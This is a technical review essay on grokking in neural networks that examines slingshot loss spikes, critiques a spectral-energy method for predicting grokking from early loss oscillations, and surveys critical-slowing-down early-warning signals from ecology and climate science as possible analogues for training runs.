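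Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking or Glitching?* that softmax collapse makes the norm grow rapidly. Normally the gradients for an example's scores sum to zero. After softmax collapse, the gradient for the correct score is zero while the others are still slightly positive, so training pushes the scores down overall. This moves the average of the last layer's weights in the opposite direction from the average feature, which makes the average feature larger. The two reinforce each other and grow exponentially.

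Eventually the growth reduces the score gap for a few borderline examples, and their gradients suddenly grow again. By then Adam's record of recent gradient sizes has shrunk to almost nothing, so Adam divides the new gradients by a tiny number. Liu, Cao and colleagues calculate an update of about 4 × 10^−4 per weight, compared with a typical 10^−5 just before, and measured the same jump. The network's predictions become almost random and the loss spikes.

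The evidence for this is good. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision, with everything else in 32-bit, removed the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to sum to zero. After the loss had reached zero, switching from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 still produced a spike at about the same time, but the network never recovered from it. This explains why slingshots need an adaptive optimizer in practice, because Adam supplies the enormous step size and can then shrink it.

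*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the loss so that it never adds a very small number to 1. For the scores 9, −9 and −9, the correct loss is about 3 × 10^−8, but the standard software returns zero. Slingshots did not occur with the corrected loss, so it is now possible to compare how well networks generalize with and without them.

Networks trained with weight decay do better without slingshots. On addition modulo 31, all five runs with the corrected loss grokked faster, and held-out accuracy ended at 100%, compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss. On a different task (a² + b² modulo 97), a network without weight decay reached 61% held-out accuracy around step 1,250, then a single spike cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, the same network continued to 85%. It generalized partially without slingshots or regularization,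 which counts against the claim that generalization requires one or the other.

Slingshots can still help in some networks. In the modular-division runs of Liu, Cao and colleagues, held-out accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Barron and colleagues suggest an explanation for networks that rescale their activations before the output layer and have no weight decay. In these networks, larger weights don't change the output but do reduce the effect of each later update, so a spike that inflates the weights acts like a cut in the learning rate.

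Liu, Cao and colleagues think that weight decay usually keeps the score gap too small for softmax collapse. But Barron and colleagues calculate that with weight decay the gap settles near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε. This is just above 16.6, where the collapse begins by their measure of the gap. Their runs with weight decay and the default settings spiked repeatedly.

### Curvature at the slingshots

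Notsawo and colleagues measured the largest and smallest curvature of the loss surface around their networks during training, including at slingshots. A negative curvature means that the surface bends downwards in some direction. The smallest curvature was usually close to zero and the largest was large. At slingshots the curvature changed sharply and the smallest value became negative.

The angle between the weights at one step and the next was nearly constant for most of training but changed abruptly at slingshots. Two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the weights over a run. Along one-dimensional slices of the loss surface, the training loss had two minima, only one of which was also a minimum of the held-out loss.

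They interpret this to mean that the network memorizes by settling into a valley of bad solutions with steep walls, and groks when it escapes. The oscillations would then come from the network running into obstacles around the valley. They warn that a few slices of a loss surface with hundreds of thousands of dimensions can be misleading.

Negative curvature at a slingshot is weak evidence for this picture. The loss does not curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so any jolt that throws the network off a minimum, even one from a rounding error, is likely to land it somewhere with negative curvature. Thilak and colleagues also saw the curvature along the update direction peak briefly at each slingshot, which is ambiguous in the same way. Both measurements change at the spike, so they would serve as a nowcast (a signal that detects an event as it happens) but would give no advance warning.

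### Which oscillations come early enough

Momentum ringing, a catapult and the edge of stability can all occur in the first 400 steps. In Notsawo and colleagues' example run, the network had only just memorized its training set by step 400.

Slingshots caused by rounding errors almost certainly can't occur as soon as a network reaches 100% training accuracy, because the average loss first has to fall to roughly 10^−7 and is normally still far above that. In Barron and colleagues' run without weight decay, the spike came at about step 1,250. The exception is training that computes the loss at lower precision. In the 16-bit format bf16, collapse begins at a score gap of about 5.5, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.004, so a network could reach it soon after memorization.

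Liu, Cao and colleagues saw both kinds of oscillation in a single run. The loss of their deliberately narrow network spiked both early and late in 32-bit precision. In 64-bit precision the late spikes vanished, but the early oscillations, which they attribute to the edge of stability, remained. Anyone with an oscillating loss curve can repeat this test. Changing b and h separately should also help identify the cause, since the formula predicts how each alters the period of momentum ringing.

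So the link between slingshots and grokking is not a reason to expect early oscillations to predict grokking. In a run without weight decay, a slingshot might still give some warning if held-out accuracy climbs in steps over many spikes, because the first spike could come long before accuracy reaches 99%.

The early oscillations all depend on the learning rate and the curvature, so across a grid of settings they may correlate with grokking only because they reflect the learning rate. The correlation need not be positive, because Notsawo and colleagues found that large learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking, and that networks generalized most at small learning rates. To be useful predictors, the oscillations would have to reflect differences in curvature between runs with the same settings, and those differences would have to affect generalization. Lewkowycz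 and colleagues found the best test accuracy in the catapult range on image classification, but they compared different learning rates. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

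## Predicting whether a run will grok from its first few hundred steps

Notsawo and colleagues began looking for an early signal after reproducing the first grokking experiments, in which some networks with small training sets took more than 100,000 epochs to show any sign of generalizing. They had noticed that loss and accuracy oscillate in networks that grok, and they conjectured that the training loss would already oscillate in the first few hundred steps. Their method reduces that part of the loss curve to a single number.

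### The procedure

The method that Notsawo and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Train the network for 400 steps and record the training loss at each one.
2. Remove the slow downward trend, so that the remaining values vary around zero.
3. Take the Fourier transform. This rewrites the 400 values as a sum of waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles within the window, and gives the amplitude of each wave.
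4. Add up the squared amplitudes. The total is the *spectral energy*.

They propose that if the early loss oscillates in this way, one can expect the network to grok later.

After step 2, a researcher could skip the Fourier transform and compute the variance of the remaining signal, because by Parseval's theorem the sum of the squared amplitudes equals the sum of the squared signal values, up to a constant factor. Apart from window length, the only choice that affects the result is how to remove the trend.

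The method also relies on full-batch training. With random batches, noise from the choice of examples would add to the energy, and a researcher would have to separate that noise from the oscillations.

### The Hjorth parameters

Notsawo and colleagues use the term *spectral signature* for any measure of oscillation in the loss. Besides the energy, they discuss three measures that Bo Hjorth introduced in 1970 for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For a signal y with rate of change y′, the Hjorth parameters are

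activity = var(y)

mobility = √(var(y′) / var(y))

complexity = mobility(y′) / mobility(y)

Activity is the strength of the signal, and it equals the spectral energy, up to a constant factor, when the signal has a mean of zero. Mobility is a typical frequency of the signal. Complexity measures how much the signal's shape differs from a sine wave.

A pure sine wave, y = A sin(ωt), is a good check. Its activity, the variance over whole cycles, is A²/2, and the variance of its rate of change is A²ω²/2, so its mobility is ω. The rate of change is a sine wave of the same frequency, so it also has mobility ω, and the complexity of the original wave is exactly 1. A ripple of amplitude 0.1 that repeats every 40 steps therefore has activity 0.005, mobility 0.157 and complexity 1.

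The formula for complexity in Notsawo and colleagues' paper lacks the final division by the mobility of y, so for a sine wave it gives the angular frequency ω instead of 1. A sine wave with a period of 40 steps would score 0.157, and one with a period of 20 steps would score 0.314. The mistake doesn't affect their results, because their plots use only the activity.

Even the correct parameters can't distinguish an oscillation from a smooth decline. If y = e^(−kt), then y′ = −ky, so the mobility is k and the complexity is 1, the same complexity as a sine wave. A loss that decays with a time constant of 50 steps has the same mobility and complexity as a sine wave with a period of 314 steps. None of the three parameters measures oscillation unless the trend has been removed.

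### Gradients and curvature

Notsawo and colleagues connect these parameters to the loss surface through *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the loss L, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss surface curves in every direction. Under gradient flow,

L′ = −‖G‖²

L″ = 2 GᵀHG = 2 Σ λᵢ (G·vᵢ)²

where the λᵢ are the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions vᵢ. So the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient. How quickly that rate changes depends on the curvature, mostly in the directions in which the gradient points. Mobility uses the variance of L′ and complexity uses the variance of L″, so in this idealized setting the first reflects gradient size and the second also reflects curvature.

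Because −‖G‖² is never positive, the loss can't rise under gradient flow, so it can't oscillate. Notsawo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the loss can rise under Adam, or when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. Their equations therefore describe the smooth part of the curve, which step 2 is supposed to remove, but not the oscillations, which the energy is supposed to measure. A steep loss surface may well cause oscillations, as the momentum example above shows, but these equations don't establish that.

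### The experiment

The transformers had two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embedding, and were trained with full-batch AdamW. The learning rate rose to its default of 0.0001 over the first 10 steps, and the default weight decay was 1. The tasks were addition modulo 97 and the composition of permutations of five objects.

For the main result, they trained on half of the equations and varied the learning rate and weight decay over a grid. They then drew two heat maps over this grid, one of held-out accuracy at step 10,000 and one of the spectral energy of the first 400 steps. They see a similarity between the maps and conclude that the energy can serve as a proxy for upcoming grokking. Networks generalized best when both the learning rate and the weight decay were small.

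The paper's appendix repeats the comparison for other training fractions and plots energy against held-out accuracy. The only accompanying text is one sentence, which reports the same similarity for many training fractions and makes no separate claim about permutations.

Judging every run at step 10,000 distorts some of these comparisons. For modular addition, the fitted curve for grokking time described earlier passes 10,000 steps when the training fraction drops to about 27%, so below that fraction even networks with good settings would typically look like failures. For permutations, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form with γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10^6 and b = 0. With the fraction in percent, this gives about 18,300 steps when half of the equations are in the training set and about 10,500 steps at 80%. A map of permutation runs at step 10,000 would therefore mostly show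 which runs were fast. The appendix includes maps with a budget of 20,000 epochs, but they show accuracy and grokking time without the energy.

Held-out accuracy is also a misleading scale for addition. According to one of their captions, accuracy on addition rises early to about the training fraction and stays there until the network groks, probably because the network quickly learns that a + b equals b + a. If 80% of the ordered pairs are in the training set, then about 80% of the held-out pairs appear there in reverse order, and the network can answer those without knowing how to add. A run stuck on this plateau would get about 50% in one heat map and 80% in another, even though neither network has grokked. Recording only whether each run grokked would avoid this problem.

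Such a map counts every run that generalizes as grokking, so a signal could do well on it by picking out runs that generalize soon after memorizing, without predicting any long delay.

### What nobody measured

The evidence is a visual match between heat maps. Notsawo and colleagues set no energy threshold for predicting grokking, and they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. They did not test the method on held-out runs. They call the correlation strong in their blog post but give no coefficient. No other group appears to have published a replication.

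A thresholded energy map can look much like the accuracy map even when the predictor misses many of the runs that grok. Suppose 30 of the 100 cells in a grid grok and the two maps agree in 90 cells. If all 10 errors are missed grokking runs, the predictor detects only 67% of the runs that grok, though most people would see a good match between the maps.

They also don't specify whether the energy should correlate positively or negatively with generalization. They write that either could be informative, since the energy doesn't measure a network's capacity. That is true, but a forecaster must choose the direction before seeing the outcomes. If either direction counts as success, almost any visible pattern in the energy map would seem to support the method.

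The paper's abstract claims that networks whose loss oscillates early will grok, which holds only if few oscillating runs fail to grok. In Communications of the ACM, Irina Rish proposes abandoning runs without oscillations. That is safe only if few of those runs would have grokked. An energy threshold could be good enough for one purpose and useless for the other.

An experiment by Notsawo and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the rule for abandoning runs. When they capped the size of the gradient during training to reduce the spikes in the loss, the networks still generalized, but more slowly. Drastically cutting the learning rate also made the spikes less visible, and the networks needed more steps to generalize. A calmer loss curve therefore doesn't rule out grokking. But these spikes mostly came late in training, and the paper doesn't give the early energy of these runs, so we can't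 tell whether Rish's rule would have discarded them.

### Low frequencies and the trend

It is unclear which frequencies in the loss curve the energy measures. According to the abstract, the method quantifies the amplitude of low-frequency components. But the method as described removes components that vary slowly, such as a constant, a straight line or a smooth curve, which a footnote classes as low-frequency. Notsawo and colleagues say they remove these with a low-pass filter, but a low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. They probably meant a high-pass filter, and by "low-frequency" they may have meant oscillations that are slow compared with the two-step flipping of an unstable optimizer. The shorter abstract listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions low frequencies. The description gives no cutoff frequency, so other researchers can't reproduce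 the filter exactly.

Removing the trend matters because the trend is far larger than any plausible oscillation. A network that assigns equal probability to 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57. If its loss then falls smoothly as 4.57 e^(−t/50), the curve has a variance of about 0.98 over 400 steps, even though it doesn't oscillate. A ripple of amplitude 0.1 has a variance of 0.005, about 200 times smaller. If the trend isn't removed, changing its time constant from 50 to 50.4 steps raises the variance as much as adding the ripple does.

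A high-pass filter alone doesn't fully remove the smooth decay. The Fourier transform treats the 400 steps as if they repeated forever, so the curve appears to jump from almost 0 back to 4.57 at the end of every window, and a jump contains waves of all frequencies. If the filter deletes every wave with fewer than 10 cycles in the window, the decay still contributes a variance of about 0.11. A ripple with a period of 40 steps passes through intact, but its variance of 0.005 is less than a twentieth of the decay's.

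It would be safer to subtract a fitted smooth curve before the transform, or to start from the logarithm of the loss. In this example the logarithm is a straight line, which is easy to subtract, and using it would also give equal weight to early and late oscillations of the same relative size. The loss is 1 near step 76 and 0.01 near step 306, so a ripple of 10% of the loss has an amplitude of 0.1 at step 76 and 0.001 at step 306. Without the logarithm, the later ripple contributes 1/10,000 as much energy, and the total energy almost entirely reflects the period in which the network is still memorizing.

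If some of the trend survived the filter, it could explain the similarity between the heat maps without any oscillation. With a time constant of 25, 50 or 100 steps, the smooth curve has a variance of 0.57, 0.98 or 1.35, so over this range a loss that falls more slowly has more energy. Lower learning rates make the loss fall more slowly, and the networks with small learning rates generalized best in this experiment. High energy and good generalization would therefore appear in the same part of the grid. True oscillations should show the opposite pattern, if anything, because Notsawo and colleagues found that large learning rates increase them, though they note that this doesn't necessarily happen in the early steps.

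How slowly the loss falls could still be a useful predictor. Notsawo and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2019), who compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalization and found that networks tended to generalize better when the start of training was harder. But this would be a different signal from loss oscillations, and a much simpler one, since it could be measured directly by counting the steps the loss takes to halve.

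### Whether the energy adds anything to the settings

The learning rate affects both the early loss curve and the final accuracy, so two heat maps with the learning rate on one axis will probably share some pattern. The energy is useful only if it improves on a prediction made from the settings alone.

In some cases, the first 400 steps can reveal little about the effect of weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the learning rate times the weight decay, which is 0.01% with the default settings. Without gradients, the weights would shrink by 4% over 400 steps and by 63% over 10,000. Doubling the weight decay would change these figures to 8% and 86%. So when the learning rate is this small, two runs with different weight decay have almost the same early loss curves, with almost the same energies, even if only one of the runs groks in time.

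*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the settings alone determine whether a run groks. The study covers 36 runs, with three random initializations for each combination of six arithmetic operations and two values of weight decay. Its signal is the gap between the second and third singular values of the network's recent weight updates, which measures how strongly those updates concentrate in two directions. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked and by a comparable amount in only 1 of the other 24. But the 12 grokking runs were exactly the runs with a weight decay of 1 on four of the six operations, so operation and weight decay are enough to classify all 36 runs correctly, compared with 35 for the signal. The comparison also uses values from after grokking, so it does not test early warning.

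The decisive experiment would compare runs that differ only in their random initialization, as recommended earlier. Their shared settings should lie near the boundary, where some initializations grok within the training budget and others don't. The researcher would compute the energy of each run's first 400 steps, train every run to the end, and calculate the AUROC of the energy as a predictor of grokking. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that the energy adds no predictive information beyond the settings.

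With 50 runs of each kind, a useless signal would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of such experiments, so a score clearly above that range would be evidence that the signal works. With 12 runs of each kind, the range widens to between about 0.26 and 0.74. At 10,000 steps each, 100 runs take a million steps, about as many as the most extreme run that Power and colleagues reported. Some of the apparent failures would need to run longer to rule out that they were merely slow.

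Notsawo and colleagues already had part of the data for such a test. To study how many dimensions the networks' activations occupy, they trained networks on modular addition at a fixed learning rate, with two to five random initializations for each training fraction from 35% to 90%. Most of those networks probably grokked, so the data could not show whether the energy distinguishes runs that grok from runs that don't. But the data could show whether runs with more early energy grok earlier than others with the same settings.

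A second experiment would test the energy across a grid of settings, where a researcher would use it. One model would predict grokking from the learning rate, weight decay and training fraction, and another would use the same settings plus the energy. Both would predict the outcome for combinations of settings left out of the fitting data. The settings-only model must be flexible enough to describe a range of good learning rates with failures on both sides. Otherwise the energy could seem useful only because it makes up for a poor model of the learning rate.

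## Critical slowing down and when it gives no warning

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for early warnings in a system's fluctuations, but they start from a theory of why the fluctuations should change. The theory concerns *critical transitions*, in which a slowly drifting system's current state becomes unstable and the system abruptly moves to another. In the standard example, nutrients can wash into a clear, shallow lake for years with little visible effect before the water turns murky. Cutting nutrients back to the level at which the lake turned murky usually doesn't make it clear again.

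### A ball in a valley

The state of such a system behaves like a ball in a valley. Small random pushes move the ball away from the bottom, and the slope brings it back. As conditions change, the valley gets shallower, so the ball takes longer to return after each push. Eventually the valley vanishes and the ball rolls into another one. This slower recovery is called *critical slowing down*. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that physicists first identified it in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

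Near the bottom of the valley, the pull on the ball is proportional to its distance x from the bottom, so

dx = −k x dt + s dW

where k is the strength of the pull, s is the size of the pushes, and dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt. Without pushes, x shrinks as e^(−kt), so the recovery time is about 1/k. As the valley flattens, k approaches zero.

An observer usually can't see k but can measure x at regular intervals. Over one interval Δt,

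x(t + Δt) = e^(−kΔt) x(t) + η

where η is the combined effect of the pushes during the interval and has variance s²(1 − e^(−2kΔt)) / (2k). The new pushes don't depend on x(t), so the variances add. If the fluctuations are steady, x has the same variance V at both times:

V = e^(−2kΔt) V + s²(1 − e^(−2kΔt)) / (2k)

Solving for V gives s²/(2k). The correlation between consecutive measurements, called the *lag-one autocorrelation*, is e^(−kΔt), the fraction of x that remains after the interval Δt.

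With s = 0.2 and Δt = 1, lowering k from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.2 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. Variance and autocorrelation are the two standard indicators, and an analyst can compute both without a model of the system.

But much of the rise comes late. The usual model of a critical transition is the *fold bifurcation*, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Its simplest form is dx/dt = a − x², which has a stable state at x = √a, where k = 2√a. If a falls steadily from 0.25 to zero, k has fallen only from 1 to 0.71 halfway through, and the variance has risen by only 41%. The variance reaches ten times its starting value after 99% of the time has passed.

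### From a record to a warning

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe the usual procedure:

1. Subtract the slow trend and any seasonal cycle, so that a drift in the average doesn't count as variance.
2. Slide a window along the record. A common starting point is a window half as long as the record, with at least 30 to 50 observations.
3. Compute the variance and the lag-one autocorrelation in each window.
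4. Test whether each indicator rises over time, usually with *Kendall's tau*.
5. Compare the result with *surrogates*, artificial records that have similar fluctuations but no approaching transition.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The values 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 0.67.

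The surrogates are necessary because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the indicators drift smoothly even in a stable system and a large tau can easily arise by chance. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, made surrogates for sediment records by simulating a process in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise, with constants taken from the data before the transition. *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record* instead randomizes the phases of the record's frequency components, which keeps the strength of every frequency but destroys any trend in the fluctuations. Because a few of the 17 abrupt climate shifts in that study could pass the test by luck, it also picks 17 random time points and counts how many follow a significant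 rise.

Slowing down also makes the indicators harder to measure, because successive values become more alike and each adds less information. In the example above, a window of 50 observations at k = 1 measures the variance about as precisely as 38 independent observations would, with a standard error of 23%. At k = 0.1, the same window is equivalent to only about 5 independent observations, and the standard error is 63%. A longer window would reduce the error, but it would also average over a period in which k was changing.

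### Transitions that outrun the signal

The theory assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a laser, which starts to emit light when the power fed into it passes a threshold. The experiment disturbed the laser with microsecond kicks and measured how long its response lasted. At constant power, the average response was longest at the threshold, as the theory predicts. When the power rose steadily, the response was longest at a point beyond the threshold, and faster increases moved that point further away. For three speeds, the paper's formula put the peak 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% above the threshold, which partly agreed with the measurements. The peak came as the laser switched on, so it gave no advance warning.

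Lead time also depends on whether one counts to the loss of stability or to the visible change that follows it. Lade and Gross (2011), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions*, simulated a population with a slowly rising death rate. Its stable state vanished at time 12.5, but the population didn't start to crash until about 13.5. Reversing the rise in death rate during that delay may still prevent the collapse, so a warning that comes after the loss of stability can be useful.

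Sparse data can remove the warning altogether. In a simulated fishery, Lade and Gross found that variance computed from one measurement a year rose only during or after the transition, while much denser data gave an earlier signal. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* examines the same problem for the ocean current that carries heat north through the Atlantic. According to the study, when a 50-year window is long enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation still takes a window of about 75 years. Closer to the threshold, random fluctuations would on average tip the current in less time than the window covers.

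In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change so fast that a system cannot keep up with its stable state and ends up in another one, even though the original state never becomes unstable. Since k never approaches zero, there is no slowing to detect.

### Jumps from a stable state

A ball can also leave a valley that isn't changing if enough random pushes happen to go the same way. This is a *noise-induced transition*. The average wait for one grows exponentially with the ratio of the valley's depth to the variance of the noise, so a modest increase in noise can shorten it greatly. Because k stays constant, neither indicator tends to rise beforehand.

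If the pushes get stronger, the variance rises without slowing. In the example, doubling s at k = 1 raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.08 but leaves the autocorrelation at 0.37. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat such a rise as a false positive, though stronger pushes do make a jump more likely. Requiring both indicators to rise would exclude this case, unless the pushes have also become correlated in time.

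A single large shock, such as a heatwave that bleaches a coral reef, gives no warning because the reef's recovery does not have to change first.

In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) describe less obvious cases. Some systems fluctuate chaotically within bounds, then collapse when a small change in conditions destroys the bounded pattern. In a simulated food chain of three species, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, but neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changed beforehand. In another model, the variance of a prey population fell as predation approached the level that caused extinction, while its autocorrelation rose. An analyst can also miss a warning by measuring the wrong variable. In a model of juveniles, adults and predators, the indicators rose only in the juvenile population, and only when the noise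 acted on juveniles alone.

### Indicators that fall

The indicators can also fall as a transition becomes more likely, instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) considers a valley that narrows while the ridge beside it keeps its height. The sides become steeper, so the ball returns faster and both indicators fall. But the ridge is also closer, so the ball escapes sooner.

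They prove that halving the valley's width cuts escape times to a quarter. In the example, k would rise from 1 to 4, the variance would fall from 0.02 to 0.005 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.02. An analyst watching for critical slowing down would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

Titus and colleagues simulated a species that dies out below a certain population size and is gradually losing its territory. Both indicators dropped by more than half on average among the populations that had not yet collapsed, and none of the 5,000 simulated populations survived past time 871. The researchers call this drop before collapse *critical speeding up*. They don't recommend it as a general alarm, because the indicators also fall when the valley gets deeper as it narrows, and a deeper valley is safer. If the valley narrows and flattens at the same time, the indicators may show no trend.

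Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that testing for a rising trend isn't enough unless a model of the system predicts the trend's direction. Without such a model, one can test for a trend in either direction, but chance trends are then more likely to count as warnings at the same threshold.

### Slowing without a jump

Slowing can also occur without an abrupt change following it. Boettiger and colleagues describe a predator-prey model in which the prey population declines smoothly as predation increases. Both indicators rise to a peak and then fall, and while they are rising, an analyst may be unable to distinguish this smooth decline from the approach to a critical transition.

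Slowing also precedes some gradual changes in stability. At a *Hopf bifurcation*, a steady state gives way to a cycle, which in the cases Boettiger and colleagues describe starts small and grows. At a *transcritical bifurcation*, a population shrinks smoothly to zero as conditions worsen, so population counts show the decline before extinction. In one experiment, researchers cut the food supply of a water flea population until it could no longer sustain itself, and the indicators rose before it died out.

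In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but have no critical transitions.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a conviction that rested on a probability. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant, who matched, was innocent. But in a city of millions several people might match, and most of them would be innocent.

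Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that studies of historical records can make the same mistake. A typical study searches history for sudden shifts, such as the end of a glacial period, cuts each record off just before the shift, computes the indicators, and counts every rising trend as a success. This search leaves out every system that didn't shift. Some of the systems it keeps will have shifted by pure chance, and their last stretch of data is unusual because a system has to take many steps in the same direction in quick succession to get over the ridge against the pull of the valley. If that run fills enough of the last window, both the variance and the autocorrelation rise although k hasn't changed, and the study wrongly counts this as a correct warning of lost stability.

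They tested this with a simulated population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. For the parameters they plot, the population settles near 504 and the threshold is about 250. They kept every parameter fixed, so the population never lost stability, and ran each simulation for 50,000 time units. In 266 runs the population collapsed by chance. For those runs they computed Kendall's tau for both indicators over the 500 measurements before the collapse, using a window half that long. These values tended to be higher than those from a random sample of all runs. They found a similar bias in a second population model with two non-zero stable states.

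The paper gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the share that collapsed was either 1.3% or 27%. The lower figure fits the paper's statement elsewhere that such collapses occurred in about 1% of simulations. The upward shift doesn't depend on which number is right.

These populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this doesn't make the warnings correct. When the warning came, a collapse was still unlikely, because the pull back to the stable state was as strong as ever. They add in a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), that any large excursion raises the variance, even if the system then returns to normal. Someone monitoring a live system would get alarms from those excursions too, but a study that includes only collapses can't count them.

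Cutting each record off earlier, at the bottom of the valley, would remove the bias, but nobody knows exactly where the bottom is, and it moves in a real approach to a transition. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold bifurcation did better. Its estimates showed no sign of approaching instability in any of the 266 collapsed runs, because detection with this model depends on a more specific pattern than a rise in variance. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the method is still not immune to the fallacy. Only replicated experiments avoid the problem entirely, since the researcher counts every replicate, whatever its outcome.

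### How often the indicators work

Controlled experiments have produced the best results. Boettiger and colleagues cite studies in which the indicators rose as researchers pushed yeast and cyanobacteria towards collapse, and another in which researchers introduced a predator into a lake and used a neighbouring lake as a control. In these cases the researchers already had good reason to expect a transition. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) compared several detrending methods and window lengths on historical climate data and found robust slowing before the abrupt warming that ended the last cold spell of the ice age. That record was chosen because it contains a transition, so it can't show how often the indicators rise when no transition follows.

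Tests that include stable systems are less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, looked for critical transitions in decades of plankton records from nine lakes. They defined a critical transition by a jump over time, a jump in response to gradual changes in the water, and two distinct levels of abundance. Only 4 of the 18 series of total plankton met this definition. They then tested the indicators on 44 series from before a transition and 242 others.

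They tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal patterns and kept the one that gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions, so their results are a best case. The best method combined several species and used a window that grows as new data arrive. On yearly data, its estimated chance of classifying a series correctly was 71% (95% interval 47% to 87%), so it may have done no better than guessing. With a sliding window on single species, the chance was 29%. This contradicts Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, who report that sliding windows generally outperform growing ones.

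O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognize transitions. On monthly data, one version recognized 92% of the series that led to a transition but also raised false alarms on 80% of those that didn't. About 15% of the series in their mix precede a transition, so at these rates only about 17% of alarms would be correct. A version trained on rescaled data missed 88% of the transitions.

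*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. The paper's models of colony decline all have a transcritical bifurcation, so the indicators should rise. But in simulations, the rise was not reliably detectable in one year of data at any sampling rate. With measurements at least every 100 days, the rise became statistically significant after about 1,600 days, far longer than a beekeeper could wait.

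Using daily average temperatures from the real hives, Proverbio and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.32 for the variance and 0.48 for the autocorrelation. Using readings every 20 minutes, they got 0.53 and 0.38. The average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 with daily averages and 0.66 with 20-minute readings. With five hives of each kind, a useless signal would have an AUROC between about 0.13 and 0.87 in 95% of such studies, so we can't conclude from these results that the average is better than the other indicators, or that any of them works.

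Proverbio and colleagues then used the average temperature as an alarm, choosing the threshold that best separated collapsing hives from surviving ones. On daily data, the alarm fired for three of the five collapsing hives and all five surviving ones. On the 20-minute data, it fired for all ten. Temperature falls in every hive in autumn, so an alarm based on a falling average will eventually fire whether or not the colony is dying.

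## Looking for critical slowing down in a training run

Grokking resembles a critical transition because a long flat stretch ends in an abrupt change. Several papers describe it in terms of critical slowing down, but they use the phrase for two different things. Across runs, the wait for generalization can grow without limit as a setting, such as the size of the training set, nears a critical value. Within one run, a network might recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as grokking approaches. Only this slower recovery could warn someone monitoring a run, because the wait across runs depends on settings fixed before training.

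### Waits that grow without limit

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) give the clearest example of a growing wait in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*. They reduce a two-class task to N points in d dimensions that all have the same label. Each coordinate is random noise with standard deviation σ. The model computes S·x + b, where S is a list of d weights and b is a single number, and classifies a point x correctly when the result is negative.

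Gradient descent can fit the training points in two ways. It can make b very negative, which classifies every possible point correctly. Or it can find a direction S in which all the training points happen to lie on the same side, which doesn't help it classify new points. For large datasets, such a direction almost always exists if d/N is above 1/2, so the model overfits forever. If d/N is below 1/2, such a direction almost never exists, and the model eventually generalizes perfectly. Just below 1/2 the direction almost exists, so S grows large and b takes a long time to overtake it. Beck and colleagues show that this delay becomes arbitrarily long only if σ is also large.

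The boundary is sharp only for large datasets. By the formula they use, 100 random points in 45 dimensions still have such a direction about 16% of the time, even though the ratio of dimensions to points (0.45) is below 1/2.

They also solve a version with just two training points, at σ and −σg, where g = 1 − 2d/N is the distance from the critical ratio. The size of σS settles at

ln(1/g) / (1 + g)

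which is 3.8 at a ratio of 0.49 and 6.2 at 0.499. Meanwhile b grows only as the logarithm of time. The model gets 95% of new points right once the size of b reaches 1.64 times that of σS. For very large σ, this implies that moving the ratio from 0.49 to 0.499 makes the wait about 50 times longer. With a 99% criterion it becomes about 270 times longer, so even the rate of divergence depends on how one defines the event.

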